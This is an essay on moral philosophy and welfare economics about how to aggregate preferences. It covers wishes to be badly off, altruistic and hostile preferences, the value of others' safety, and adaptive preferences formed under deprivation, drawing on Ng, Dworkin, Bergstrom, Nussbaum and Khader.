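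This neat solution implies that nobody can have an all-or-nothing wish to be badly off, one that is fully satisfied when their welfare is just below zero and not satisfied at all when it is zero. Someone in a bad mood might insist that he has such a wish, since only the news that his welfare was negative would satisfy him. Skow replies that this person is confusing getting what he wants with feeling satisfied. Skow may be right, but if people can't tell by reflection how a near miss affects them, someone calculating their welfare will have trouble telling too. Skow suspects that a runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes 3:01 has partly got what he wanted, but Skow has no general account of how to tell how much, or how slow the runner must be before the result makes his life worse.

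The solution also changes totals that were already consistent. With M at 40, the peanut eater's welfare is 16 instead of 10, because his wish to be badly off is only partly frustrated.

### Using judgements instead of desires

Dale Dorsey thinks that what benefits a person depends on what that person judges to be good for him. Kelley explains in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* that these are the judgements the person would make under certain ideal conditions. Davies (2023) points out in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* that this deals with the case of Epimenides if the judgements must also be coherent. A person can want his life to go badly for him, but he can't coherently judge that its going badly is good for him. So we ignore that judgement, and Epimenides' total is −5.

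This view also fits the martyr who thinks dying will be bad for him but worth it. It has difficulty with people who don't make such judgements. According to *Desire versus judgment subjectivism about welfare* (2022), Eden Lin and Anthony Kelley have given examples of people who seem to have positive welfare without judging anything to be good for them. A baby enjoying a bath is surely doing well, though she has no opinion about what is good for her.

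Davies also thinks that judgement-based theories have a paradox of their own. In the example, Pythagoras has made many judgements about what would be good for him. Leaving aside one judgement, which Davies calls Ten, exactly nine have been satisfied and his lifetime welfare is neutral. Ten is the judgement that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements were satisfied. If Ten is satisfied, then ten of his judgements are satisfied, so Ten is not satisfied after all. If Ten is not satisfied, then only nine are, which means that Ten is satisfied. We therefore can't say whether his life went well or badly.

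Requiring coherence doesn't obviously help here. Someone who thinks it good for her to eat Julia Child's recipes and bad for her to eat French food has to revise one of these judgements, because the recipes are French. But Pythagoras could have satisfied Ten if he had satisfied only eight of his other judgements. Davies compares him to a customer who wants two cakes and can afford only one, and who is unlucky but not incoherent. If we ignored every judgement that a person couldn't satisfy along with his others, we would have to say that someone who wanted to be both a chef and an accountant lost nothing by giving up accountancy.

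Pythagoras might also avoid the number ten only because he thinks it brings bad luck, in which case we can correct his mistake. Davies therefore supposes that he has forgotten the superstition and now thinks avoiding ten is good in itself. More information won't change his mind, and on a theory that bases welfare on his own judgements, we can't tell him he is wrong about what is good for him.

Ten seems much less worrying than a wish to be badly off. Davies acknowledges that a hedonist would also be puzzled about whether Ten is satisfied, so Heathwood's reply is more convincing here than for Epimenides. Guilt like Jeff's is also much more common than feelings like Pythagoras's about ten.

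### What to enter in the calculation

Someone calculating a person's welfare should first ask whether he wants a particular hardship or wants to be badly off as such. She can count a wish for a particular hardship along with his other desires. If he wants to be badly off as such, she should work out the balance of everything else before deciding whether to count that wish. The table shows the result for a wish of strength 10, again with M at 40.

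| Balance of other desires | Simplest desire theory | Skow's simplest version | Wish left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| −5 | No consistent total | −4 | −5 |
| −20 | −10 | −16 | −20 |

If the wish is equally strong under every option, all three methods rank the options in the same order whenever they give a total. So the choice of method hardly matters if nobody else's welfare is affected. For example, Kraut's guilty man is better off in a pleasant job at 20 than in a miserable one at −20, however we treat his guilt.

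Which theory we choose can matter when other people are involved. Suppose either the guilty man or another worker has to do the miserable job, and the other worker would lose 30 by doing it. On the simplest theory the guilty man would lose only 20, going from 10 to −10, so he should do it. He would lose 32 on Skow's version and 40 if we leave out his wish, so in either case the other worker should do it.

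It seems best to leave a wish to be badly off out of the calculation. Otherwise we would give the worst jobs to people who hate themselves, on the ground that they lose less by doing them. But if we leave it out, we can no longer say that getting what one wants is always a benefit, and we need a reason for the exception besides avoiding a paradox. The test of whose sake a desire is for may provide that reason in the case of Jeff, who wants punishment for the sake of justice, but it is less clear that it covers the man in the bar.

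When there is no consistent total, someone who insists on counting every desire can still compare the options using both values, which for Epimenides are +5 and −15. If the same option is best either way, she can choose it without solving the paradox. Otherwise, she has to change her theory or admit that it can't settle the case.

The wish can still matter morally even if it is left out of the welfare calculation. The penitent at the bridge may deserve to suffer, and the commander may think the penitent has a right to refuse the long fuse. But if she gives him the short one, she can't say it is for his own good.

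## Keeping wants about other people from distorting the total

A guilty man's desire to be badly off is about his own life, but people also want things to go well for their children and badly for their enemies. If an analyst measures welfare by how strongly people want each option, she will include these wants too, and some people will count for more than others even if she intends to treat everyone equally.

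### How other people's feelings change a person's weight

Suppose that what a person wants depends on his own welfare and on other people's:

Uᵢ = aᵢwᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼwⱼ

Here Uᵢ is how strongly person i favours an option, wᵢ is his own welfare under it, and the sum runs over everyone else. aᵢ is now how much he cares about his own welfare, rather than a weight the analyst chooses, and cᵢⱼ is how much he cares about person j's. A selfish person has an a of 1 and a c of 0 for everyone. Someone who is only just willing to give up 1 unit of welfare so that his sister gains 2 has a c of 0.5 for her. If he wants her to do badly, his c for her is negative.

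If we add up everyone's U and collect the terms that contain person j's welfare, his weight in the total is

aⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼ

where the sum now runs over everyone who has feelings about him. So his weight is how much he cares about himself plus how much everybody else cares about him.

Suppose we can give something to Ann, who would gain 10, or to Bob, who would gain 8. Ann gives Bob's gains half as much weight as her own, and Bob doesn't care about Ann.

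| | If Ann gets it | If Bob gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's wants | 10 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Bob's wants | 0 | 8 |
| Total of wants | 10 | 12 |
| Total welfare | 10 | 8 |

Adding up wants favours Bob, although Ann would benefit more. Ann also wants the thing more for herself than for Bob, by 10 to 4. She isn't fond enough of Bob to give it up for him, but she loses it because her fondness is counted in his favour.

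Suppose that Ann moves away and Bob has four neighbours who each dislike him at −0.3. His weight is 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the total falls by 2 if he gains 10 and rises if someone breaks his windows.

Adding up wants also disadvantages people who care little about themselves. Suppose a volunteer has an a of 0.2 and no one else cares about him. Dying lowers his welfare by 40 but takes only 8 off the total. If he cares about the villagers at 0.5, their gain of 30 counts as 45, with the extra 15 coming from his concern for them. Adding up wants gives 45 − 8 = +37 in favour of sending him, while adding up welfare gives 30 − 40 = −10. Similarly, if he loses 20 by going without treatment for a broken leg, his loss counts as only 4. A hospital that added up wants would therefore give its one free bed to a selfish man with a sprained wrist, whose loss of 5 counts in full.

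Multiplying all the volunteer's wants by 5 to protect him, so that his a becomes 1, moves the total even further from −10. It also raises his c for the villagers to 2.5, so their gain counts as 30 × 3.5 = 105 and the total becomes 105 − 40 = +65. We can't tell from his choices which scale is right, because he would make the same choices on either.

This matters only because some people receive more care than others. If every person's weight were 1.5, every total would be 50% larger and the options would stay in the same order. But a popular woman with six children gets far more care than an old man who has outlived his friends, though he may need more help than she does.

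### Counting only welfare

The simplest remedy is to add up only the w's. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, defends this with an example much like Ann's, in which one person's welfare counts 1.5 times because someone else cares about it. He calls this double counting. The total already includes that person's welfare in full, so anyone else's concern for it should add nothing.

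One might reply that Bob deserves the extra weight because Ann cares about him and he doesn't care about her. Ng compares this to laws against neglecting children. Their purpose should be to make a child's welfare count as much as the parents', not more.

Economists have told Ng that they doubt concern for others can lead people to choose less happiness for themselves. If Ann willingly gives something up for Bob, they say, she must be happier for doing so. Ng answers with a story about a devil who gives you two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives you 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you 999 trillion and everyone else a very pleasant life. You will forget the choice afterwards, so you can't feel guilty or proud. Most people would press the second button, even though it would make them slightly less happy.

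Feelings about other people still count if they affect how well one's own life goes. Ng calls this "minding", as opposed to merely "concerning" oneself with others. Suppose one of two women must die, chosen by lot. They are alike except that the first has no close friends and the second has many relatives who would suffer badly if she died. Most people would hope the second woman survives. The extra loss if she dies is her relatives' grief, so including it doesn't count her own life twice.

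Ng defines welfare as happiness, but a desire theorist can use his argument too. On Barrett's view, Ann's own welfare doesn't increase when she gets what she wants for Bob's sake. Lukas, who counts every satisfied desire, would say that Bob's gain benefits two people and that the total of 12 is correct. So the double-counting objection succeeds only if we already assume that Ann doesn't benefit from Bob's gain.

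Ng's remedy deals well with Ann and the volunteer, but it may not help Bob. Suppose his four neighbours actually feel worse when he does well, and each loses 3 units when he gains 10. Total welfare still changes by 10 − 12 = −2, as before, because Ng counts the unhappiness that their hatred causes them. He allows that we may have to ignore many such feelings in practice because of their side effects, but that is a weak defence for Bob if the side effects are small.

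Counting guilt also has odd results, as Gilbert and Hayashi show for road accidents in *Do Good Citizens Need Good Laws?* Suppose an accident costs a pedestrian 100, and a lawmaker teaches drivers to feel half of any harm they cause. If their guilt counts, the total harm from each accident rises to 150. Gilbert and Hayashi think economics can't compare totals that rest on different preferences, so they don't conclude that kinder drivers make society worse off. If the lawmaker ignores the guilt, the total stays at 100, and drivers need to pay only 50 in damages to take the right amount of care, because they already feel the other 50 as guilt. But then the lawmaker has deliberately given people a painful feeling and left it out of her total, which Gilbert and Hayashi call the "virtue paradox". The pedestrian may also wonder why she should recover only half her loss because the driver feels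 guilty.

### Excluding hostility

We could instead leave out people's hostile wants and feelings, whether or not frustrating them makes anyone unhappy. Harsanyi proposed excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice. His reason, as Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, is that utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and no amount of goodwill towards one man could oblige me to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi would exclude only the spiteful part of that man's personality, so his other preferences would still count.

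The philosopher R. M. Hare thought utilitarians could manage without this exclusion. Critics had asked what a utilitarian would say if Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that satisfying this desire outweighed all the suffering it caused. Hare admitted that the desire should then be satisfied, but said that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire and that we shouldn't judge a moral theory by fantastic cases.

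Chang replies that the desires needn't be intense if enough people have them. In our formula, Bob's weight falls below zero when the number of people who dislike him, multiplied by the strength of their dislike, exceeds 1. If each person's dislike has a strength of only 0.001, this takes 1,001 people. Counting hostility at half its strength doesn't help much, because 2,001 people would then be enough. Chang therefore thinks we should leave hostility out entirely.

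Hare also argued that our moral intuitions suit ordinary life and may mislead us in strange cases. As Chang says, even if that's true, it doesn't show that they are wrong about this case. The problem also arises in less exotic cases, such as a law against homosexuality or a restriction on immigration. If the other harms and benefits of such a law are nearly equal, the satisfaction that bigots get from it could decide the result. Some utilitarians hope that bigots will change their minds if we refuse to indulge them, which would make everyone better off in the long run. But it would still be wrong to expel a minority even if the majority's prejudices were sure to last forever.

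It is harder to say which feelings are hostile. A job applicant wants the other applicants to fail, but only because he wants the job. Harsanyi's exclusion should presumably not apply to him, since he would be just as happy if the others found better jobs elsewhere. A woman who resents the man who attacked her wants him to suffer, and perhaps she is right to. Resentment is on Harsanyi's list, but it seems unkind to group hers with sadism.

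The usual way to protect unpopular people is to give them rights, which rule out some decisions whatever the total. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, thinks this gives up on preferences too soon and that we should try cleaning them first. Chang describes Goodin's method as an "input filter", which excludes certain preferences before the rest are added up. Suppose Bob has a right not to be driven out of town. His neighbours can't expel him, but if their dislike still counts, the council has a reason never to mend his street. A filter would protect him there as well. It could also protect him from an insult, since a council that weighs his neighbours' pleasure in getting rid of him has treated him badly even if it lets him stay.

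Goodin looks for reasons to launder preferences that don't depend on an outsider's idea of what people ought to want. For example, Bob's neighbours might agree to ignore one another's views about how they live, since each would rather give up his say over the others than have them decide how he lives. This bargain works well when everyone is somewhat unpopular, but less well if Bob is the only person anyone dislikes, because his neighbours then have nothing to gain from it.

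Hostile preferences also matter to anyone building machines to serve people in general. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines that would aim only to satisfy human preferences, which they would learn about from human behaviour. A machine that simply added up those preferences would give Bob a weight of −0.2. Russell discussed Harsanyi's exclusion and favoured ignoring people's wishes for others to suffer.

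### Excluding every want about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude friendly wants as well as hostile ones. He distinguished a personal preference, for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, from an external preference, about what other people get. His example is a law school that admits only white students. A white applicant may support this policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. He may also feel more sympathy for other white people and want them to do well. Dworkin counted this as external too, even though the applicant wishes nobody harm.

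According to Dworkin, utilitarianism appeals to us because it treats each person's wishes equally. If external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much other people like him or approve of the way he lives. Dworkin called this a form of double counting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that leaving these preferences out is undercounting, because it ignores some of the wishes of people who care about others. Chang thinks the label begs the question, since counting these preferences looks like double counting only if we have already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he had used the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

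Hart's complaint is stronger if we are adding up preferences than if we are adding up welfare. In an election, Ann might reasonably object if officials ignored her vote because she had cast it for Bob's sake. But if we are measuring how well Ann's life goes, and getting what she wants for Bob's sake does nothing for her, leaving that preference out doesn't undercount her welfare.

Dworkin also argued that a Nazi's preference for Jews to get less than other people rests on a political theory that contradicts the utilitarian's view that everyone counts equally. A utilitarian who counted the preference would, he thought, be treating as neutral a theory that she must regard as false. Chang objects that this argument would exclude far more than Nazism. John Rawls's theory of justice, for instance, is egalitarian but not utilitarian, so a utilitarian would have to ignore his followers' political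 preferences too. She can also think a theory false and still count the wishes of people who believe it without contradicting herself. But this puts her in an awkward position, because what she recommends will depend on how many people hold views she considers mistaken.

This argument also doesn't cover some of the preferences that Dworkin wanted to exclude. A man who would rather see jobs go to people from his own village may just like them more, without having any political theory. Chang thinks we should ignore his preference because an impartial observer, who cared equally about everyone, would have no reason to satisfy a want that came from caring about people unequally.

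Chang disagrees with Dworkin about people whose moral views affect how they live. An ascetic may want to consume less so that other people can have more. Dworkin thought this wish depended on an external preference and so shouldn't count. But if we leave it out, the ascetic seems to be making a mistake by living simply, and a planner would have a reason to get him to buy more. The planner would also have a reason to discourage people who recycle out of conviction from doing so. Chang cites an example from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who defend counting all preferences. One opera singer performs for the money, while another wouldn't perform for the money alone but loves to please an audience. If the second singer's pleasure doesn't count, she shouldn't perform.

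Chang therefore excludes what people want for others but keeps what they want for themselves, even when their reasons are moral. If someone finds pornography degrading, Chang counts her wish not to see it in the street, but not her wish that her neighbour not read it in bed. That seems sensible, but it depends on telling the two kinds of want apart, which is no easier here than it was for Overvold.

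### When everyone wants the same thing

All these remedies can lead us to override what people want, sometimes even when everyone agrees. Suppose a mother would gain 10 from some food and her son would gain 8. She counts his gains 1.5 times as much as her own, so she would rather he had the food, by 12 to 10. He would rather have it too. But we would maximize total welfare by giving it to her, and it would be absurd to force her to eat it.

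An official who counts only welfare can avoid this by letting the mother do as she likes. If he has to decide who gets the food, he can give it to her because she would benefit more, and she can then hand it to her son. He can let her act on her kindness without counting it as an extra benefit. Chang holds a similar view about the ascetic, that we shouldn't interfere just because we disapprove of how someone has chosen between his own interests and his concern for others.

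This is less satisfactory if the official can't give the mother something she can pass on, as when he has to decide which of them to operate on. Chang would then let him follow the rule that an option is better if everyone prefers it. On his view, ideas of fairness, including the exclusion of external preferences, should apply only when people disagree and somebody wants to rely on those ideas. The mother has every right to complain if someone ignores her interests, but she doesn't want to.

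Chang was responding to arguments that fairness and unanimity must conflict. In 1970 Sen showed that if people have certain rights, such as a right to read a book that others disapprove of, the result may be one everybody would prefer to avoid. Sen concluded that we shouldn't always follow unanimous preferences, while Kaplow and Shavell concluded that we should reject fairness. Chang argued that we can keep both principles because people can give up their rights when they would all rather do so.

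If the villagers want the volunteer to go, and nobody else's wishes are relevant, Chang's rule supports the mission even though total welfare falls by 10. But suppose one old villager would slightly prefer to die himself rather than let a young man do it. Then people no longer agree, the exclusion applies, and the total of −10 counts against the mission. It is strange that such a mild objection reverses the result. Chang admits his proposals break conditions that theorists often impose on social choices, but he thinks those conditions are too strict. The volunteer could reply more simply that his life is his own to risk.

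### Putting a value on other people's safety

Analysts face the same question about altruism when they value safety. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $500 to reduce their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $5 million, and we would expect one fewer death, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $5 million. But most people would also pay something to make others safer. If each would pay another $200 for this, should analysts raise the figure to $7 million?

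The amounts may be much larger than that. Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (2004) describes a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. The payments were hypothetical, but even if people exaggerated a good deal, including their altruism could change the result of almost any study.

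Bergstrom uses the example of a couple considering a bigger flat to explain why we should usually leave out what people would pay for someone else's benefit. She would have a study, which is worth $100 a month to her, and he would have a lounge, which is worth $100 a month to him. Each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have a room. The extra rent is $250 a month. If we count everything they would pay, the benefits are $300 and they should take the flat. But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and loses $25. Each also feels half of the other's loss, which adds another $12.50, so both would regret moving for each other's sake.

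The mistake was to count the pleasure they take in each other's rooms but not their dislike of each other's bills. Someone who cares about another person's whole welfare cares about both. Bergstrom therefore recommends asking each of them what the flat is worth to them personally, ignoring any benefit to the other. The answers add up to $200, so they should stay where they are.

The case is different when people care only about someone's safety. Suppose a crash barrier outside a woman's house costs 80. The protection is worth 60 to her, and her father would pay 30 for her to have it. If he cares only about her safety, he can pay 25 and she can pay 55, which leaves each of them 5 better off. But suppose he would pay 30 because he values each unit of her overall welfare at 0.5, so a gain of 60 to her is worth 30 to him. Under the same deal, she is only 5 better off after paying her 55. That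 is worth 2.5 to him, and he has paid 25 for it. No other split of the cost would leave them both better off.

In *Altruism and the Value of Other People's Safety* (1991), Jones-Lee proved a general version of this within a utilitarian framework. He showed that analysts should fully count what people would pay for others' safety if, and only if, the people paying care about nothing else that affects the others' welfare. *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life* (1992) extended his analysis to more kinds and degrees of altruism. Most people probably care about both their neighbours' safety and their money, so the effect of altruism depends on how much they care about each. According to Long, in *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, analysts who ignore altruism undervalue life if people care more about others' safety than about their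 wealth, and overvalue it if the reverse is true.

Bergstrom thinks the most we can learn from a cost-benefit study is whether the costs can be shared in a way that leaves everyone with more of what they want. A father who wants his daughter to have a barrier, and doesn't mind if she can't afford to heat her house, would gladly pay towards one she wouldn't buy alone, so their wants leave room for a deal. Bergstrom therefore counts this father's concern but not that of a father who cares about her whole life. This may seem unfair, but he isn't trying to judge whose concern is more admirable, or even how much better people's lives would go.

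In a welfare calculation, we should leave out what either father wants purely for his daughter's sake, because her safety is already in the total. But if he would sleep better knowing that she was safe, we should count his better sleep. So an economist and a utilitarian can both be right even if they treat the same barrier and the same 30 differently.

The economist's test also has a limit. Bergstrom shows that a project can fail when we count only private values and still be something everyone wants. Suppose a rich man would happily pay 100 for a ramp that is worth 80 to his poor neighbour, because 80 means far more to her than 100 does to him. Both would like the ramp, but she would be better off if he gave her the 100 in cash. If we counted his generosity as a benefit of the ramp, we could justify almost any small waste of money that helped poor people. Bergstrom therefore thinks we should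 first assume that no gifts remain that would please both sides, and then evaluate public projects.

### Whether wanting something badly gives you a claim to it

Even after we remove every want that is purely for other people's sake, someone may want something for himself so badly that it dominates the total. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denied that this makes the man's claim to our help with the monument as strong as a claim to our help in getting enough to eat, even if both required the same sacrifice from us.

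Suppose the man's desire for food has a strength of 10 and his desire for the monument has a strength of 12. His equally hungry neighbour also wants food with a strength of 10. We can afford either a block of stone for the man or a meal for his neighbour. If we decide by adding up desires, we should buy the stone, but most of us would buy the meal. Scanlon thought the strength of a person's claim depends on how urgent his interest is, by a standard that people with different tastes could accept, and not on how much he wants the thing.

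The man could protest that he knows what hunger is like and has decided that the monument matters more. If we offer him only food, we are giving him what we would want in his place. Barrett might answer that the man wants the monument for his god's sake, so it doesn't benefit him. But suppose he also wants it for his own sake, because it would give meaning to his life. A desire theorist then has to say that the monument would do him more good than the meal would do his neighbour. Scanlon can accept this and still say that other people have to keep us from starving but don't have to pay for whatever gives our lives meaning.

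If that is right, we can't decide how to divide our help just by adding up welfare, because 12 units from a monument may give a weaker claim than 10 from a meal. A utilitarian will find this hard to accept. She could point out that paying for monuments would give people a reason to develop expensive passions, or to pretend to have them. That is a good practical reason not to buy the stone, but it doesn't apply to a sincere man whose passion nobody else will ever hear about.

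Scanlon's view also has an awkward consequence. If we give the man a meal, he may sell it to buy stone for his monument and be just as hungry the next day. His hunger would still be urgent, so it seems that we should feed him again, and he would eventually get his monument at our expense. We could refuse to feed him after the first few times, but then we would be letting him starve because he is devout.

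The volunteer needs help too, since he has no explosives of his own. His commander has a good reason to give him some while the villagers are in danger. If the villagers have already escaped and the bridge no longer matters, he may want to die for them as much as ever, but the commander should keep the explosives.

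## Weighing preferences formed under deprivation

Adding up what people want can give too little weight to those who grew up deprived, because they may hardly want things that would do them a great deal of good. It can also give too much weight to a man who longs to build a monument.

Suppose a district can afford either a clinic in a poor village or a golf course near the town. Forty villagers would use the clinic, but they have never had one and see illness as unavoidable, so each wants it with a strength of only 2. Twenty townspeople each want the golf course with a strength of 6. Adding up the preferences gives the golf course 120 and the clinic 80, so the golf course is chosen even if the clinic would save several lives.

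Now suppose a charity had built the clinic five years ago. The villagers have seen their children recover there, and each has a preference of strength 9 for keeping it. If the district considers closing it to pay for the golf course, the calculation strongly favors keeping the clinic.

| | No clinic yet | Clinic open for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Forty villagers want the clinic | 40 × 2 = 80 | 40 × 9 = 360 |
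| Twenty townspeople want the golf course | 20 × 6 = 120 | 20 × 6 = 120 |
| Higher total | Golf course | Clinic |

The villagers are equally likely to fall ill in both columns, but someone who adds up their wants would refuse to build the clinic and would also refuse to close it if it already existed. Excluding wants that come from spite or altruism would not change this, because each villager wants the clinic for his own sake. If there is a mistake, it is in the figure for his own welfare.

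### People who have learned to want less

Preferences formed under deprivation are usually called adaptive, a term from Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1982), because people adjust what they hope for to what they can get. Elster's example is a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian would apparently see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his lack of desire is a poor reason for giving them to someone else.

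Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who had never hoped for much. Martha Nussbaum describes the survey he used as evidence in *Women and Human Development* (2000). An Indian public health institute carried it out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent". Only 2.5 per cent of widows did so, and none chose "indifferent", although widows tended to have less food and poorer health. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation show less dissatisfaction, and that utilitarians build this distortion into their totals.

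The difference is striking, but the two percentages don't measure how ill these widows were. Some may not have wanted to complain to a stranger. Nussbaum adds that the widowers may have been unusually discontented, because they had lost the people who looked after them. A widow who hates being ill but keeps quiet about it has a strong desire that the survey missed, so only a widow who has stopped minding her illness is a problem for desire theory itself.

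Nussbaum also describes women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest or spend time wishing for something better, because she thought that was how things were. Vasanti stayed for years with an abusive husband. She always thought the abuse was bad, but saw it as part of a woman's lot and only later came to believe she had a right not to suffer it.

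In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had not considered themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they protected their food from flies, washed more often and demanded clean water from the local government. They were also much more discontented, but they were pleased with the changes and wouldn't have gone back. A hedonist who compared their moods just before and just after the programme might still conclude that it had harmed them.

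### Deciding which preferences are adaptive

Elster identified adaptive preferences by how they form. They arise without the person's control or awareness, so a monk who deliberately trains himself to want less doesn't have them. Nor does someone who tries the grapes and finds they really are sour. As a practical test, Elster suggested that necessity can't have shaped someone's desire to do something if they are free to do it or not. The volunteer at the bridge wants to stay and die but could slip away, so his wish isn't adaptive by this test.

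The philosopher Ben Colburn agrees that the process is what matters. He thinks the problem is covert influence, meaning that the person can't be aware of why he has the preference. If the fox told himself that he found the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he would struggle to keep finding them sour. The volunteer, however, can say that he wants to destroy the bridge because an army is coming and still want it just as much.

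These tests fit the fox well, but Nussbaum points out that people often adjust their hopes in the same way without harm. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Other children want to fly like birds, or hope to play professional basketball but stop growing too soon. Most of them eventually want something else and are probably better off for it. Elster's account also leaves out people who never wanted the grapes, such as the many women whose families taught them from birth to expect little.

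Elster was thinking of people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum replies that we can't distinguish them from a short person who gives up on a basketball career by how their preferences formed. We need a theory of justice to say that people have a right to political equality but not to a career in basketball.

Serene Khader therefore includes the content of the preference in her definition. As Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, reports, Khader calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

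1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
3. We don't think she would have formed it in good conditions.

The villagers' indifference to the clinic qualifies because it is bad for their health, they acquired it in a place without doctors, and people who grow up with good doctors rarely share it. Giving up basketball doesn't, since a person can flourish without it.

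Read literally, though, the definition also covers the volunteer. Dying at thirty is hardly consistent with his flourishing. He formed the wish while an army was invading, and he wouldn't have formed it in peacetime. Yet nothing seems wrong with his values. So meeting all of Khader's conditions can't be enough reason to discount a preference.

Anita Superson's test is who benefits from a desire. It picks out desires that people acquire under oppression and that harm them while serving their oppressors. It would cover a wife who has learned to want only what suits her domineering husband. John Stuart Mill had already explained why such desires are useful to oppressors. In a passage that Nussbaum quotes, he wrote that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and that they used education to get her.

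The volunteer's wish is not suspect under Superson's test, because he dies for villagers who have never oppressed him. But the test doesn't obviously cover the villagers who don't care about a clinic. Nobody has kept them indifferent in order to benefit from it, although the golfers happen to benefit.

### The woman who eats last

Suppose a woman's parents taught her that a good wife serves her husband and sons first and eats whatever is left. There would be enough food if the family shared it equally, but she is thin and often tired. She says she doesn't want any more. An equal share would improve her life by 10, but she wants it with a strength of only 1. Her husband and sons already have plenty, and they want the extra food with a strength of 3. A welfare calculation that adds up the strength of people's wants would therefore leave the food with the men.

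She and the volunteer both put other people first, and both sincerely say that they want to. We can't explain the difference between them by saying that her upbringing caused her wish, because his upbringing probably caused his too, perhaps through songs about heroes.

It matters more that he knows what he is giving up. He thinks forty more years would be well worth having, and he gives them up for something he considers more important. The woman doesn't consider her hunger much of a loss, because she has learned that it doesn't matter. Other people also gain more from his sacrifice, which saves a village, than from her hunger, which provides second helpings for men who aren't hungry. That would be a reason to change the arrangement even if there were nothing wrong with her values.

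We can also ask what each of them would do if the sacrifice became unnecessary. If the volunteer had a long fuse, he would light it and go home. If the family had twice as much food, the woman might still eat last and leave most of it for the others. A volunteer who refused the long fuse because he thought his life wasn't worth saving would be more like her than like a free martyr.

A mother in a famine may behave the same way for a different reason. She gives her only meal to her two hungry children, although she wants food as much as anyone does and would eat a second meal if she got one. Khader distinguishes people like her, who face a terrible trade-off, from people whose values have become distorted. An aid worker who saw only that both women gave away their food might conclude that neither wanted the food much and send the next delivery elsewhere.

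The famine example also shows how much we can correct by leaving out concern for others. The mother wants food for herself with a strength of 10, and wants even more strongly for her children to have it. If we leave out what each woman wants for the sake of others, the mother's desire for food still counts as 10, while that of the woman who eats last counts as 1.

*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on a marriage to a man with money. The paper argues that forced trade-offs like hers are not adaptive preferences, although many writers classify them that way. For someone calculating welfare, this seems the better way to use the term. The mother's wants don't need correcting, since she would drop the marriage plan if she had enough food. The volunteer isn't an exception, because he too is making the best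 of a terrible choice.

According to Robeyns, Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, misread trade-offs, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Villagers who rarely visit a clinic may care a great deal about their health but be unable to afford the bus.

### Doubts about the idea

Harriet Baber defends desire theory by arguing that people can put up with something without preferring it. Jayamma accepted low pay, but she would surely have taken equal pay if the kiln's owner had offered it. The women in Andhra Pradesh would have chosen clean water if they had known they could have it. So a desire theorist can agree with Nussbaum that these women were badly off, and say this is because they weren't getting what they would have preferred.

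This is persuasive but incomplete, because a welfare calculation also depends on how strong a preference is. The villagers always preferred having a clinic to not having one, yet the calculation still favored the golf course. On Heathwood's view that only genuine attraction matters, people who have stopped letting themselves long for things may do even worse, because they have little attraction left to count.

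A desire theorist can answer that we should look at people's whole lives. If the clinic opens, the villagers will soon want it with a strength of 9 and will have it. That seems to give the right result, although the analyst now has to predict wants that nobody has yet.

Donald Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational. Suppose a man who can't have children comes to love teaching and no longer wishes he were a father. It would be unkind, and probably false, to tell him he is only pretending not to want children. Bruckner would decide which adaptive preferences are worth pursuing by how the person who has them appraises them. This works well for the teacher, but the woman who eats last may be just as satisfied with her preference, because she learned to approve of it when she learned to have it.

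Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the preferences in the usual examples are objectionable, which he leaves open, it can't be because they are adaptive. To see why this is plausible, suppose a second woman also eats too little, but got the idea from a novel about a saint. If going hungry does the first woman no good, it presumably does the second no good either. And if teaching is good for the man who can't have children, it doesn't seem to matter that he took it up because he had to.

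Dorsey may well be right about what makes it good or bad to satisfy a preference. But analysts often use preferences only as evidence of how people are doing, and then it helps to know how the preferences formed. If a man has eaten nothing for two days, his praise of a restaurant is weaker evidence that the food is good, though his hunger doesn't make the food bad. Similarly, when we know that widows have learned not to complain, the fact that few of them do is weaker evidence that they are doing well.

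It is hard to say how common adaptive preferences are. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that people's aspirations depended on their social background and experience. Even among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. That fits the idea that deprived people learn to want less, but some who left may have wanted to stay and felt that their families needed the money. David Clark's 2009 review of work on developing countries found only limited support for widespread adaptation.

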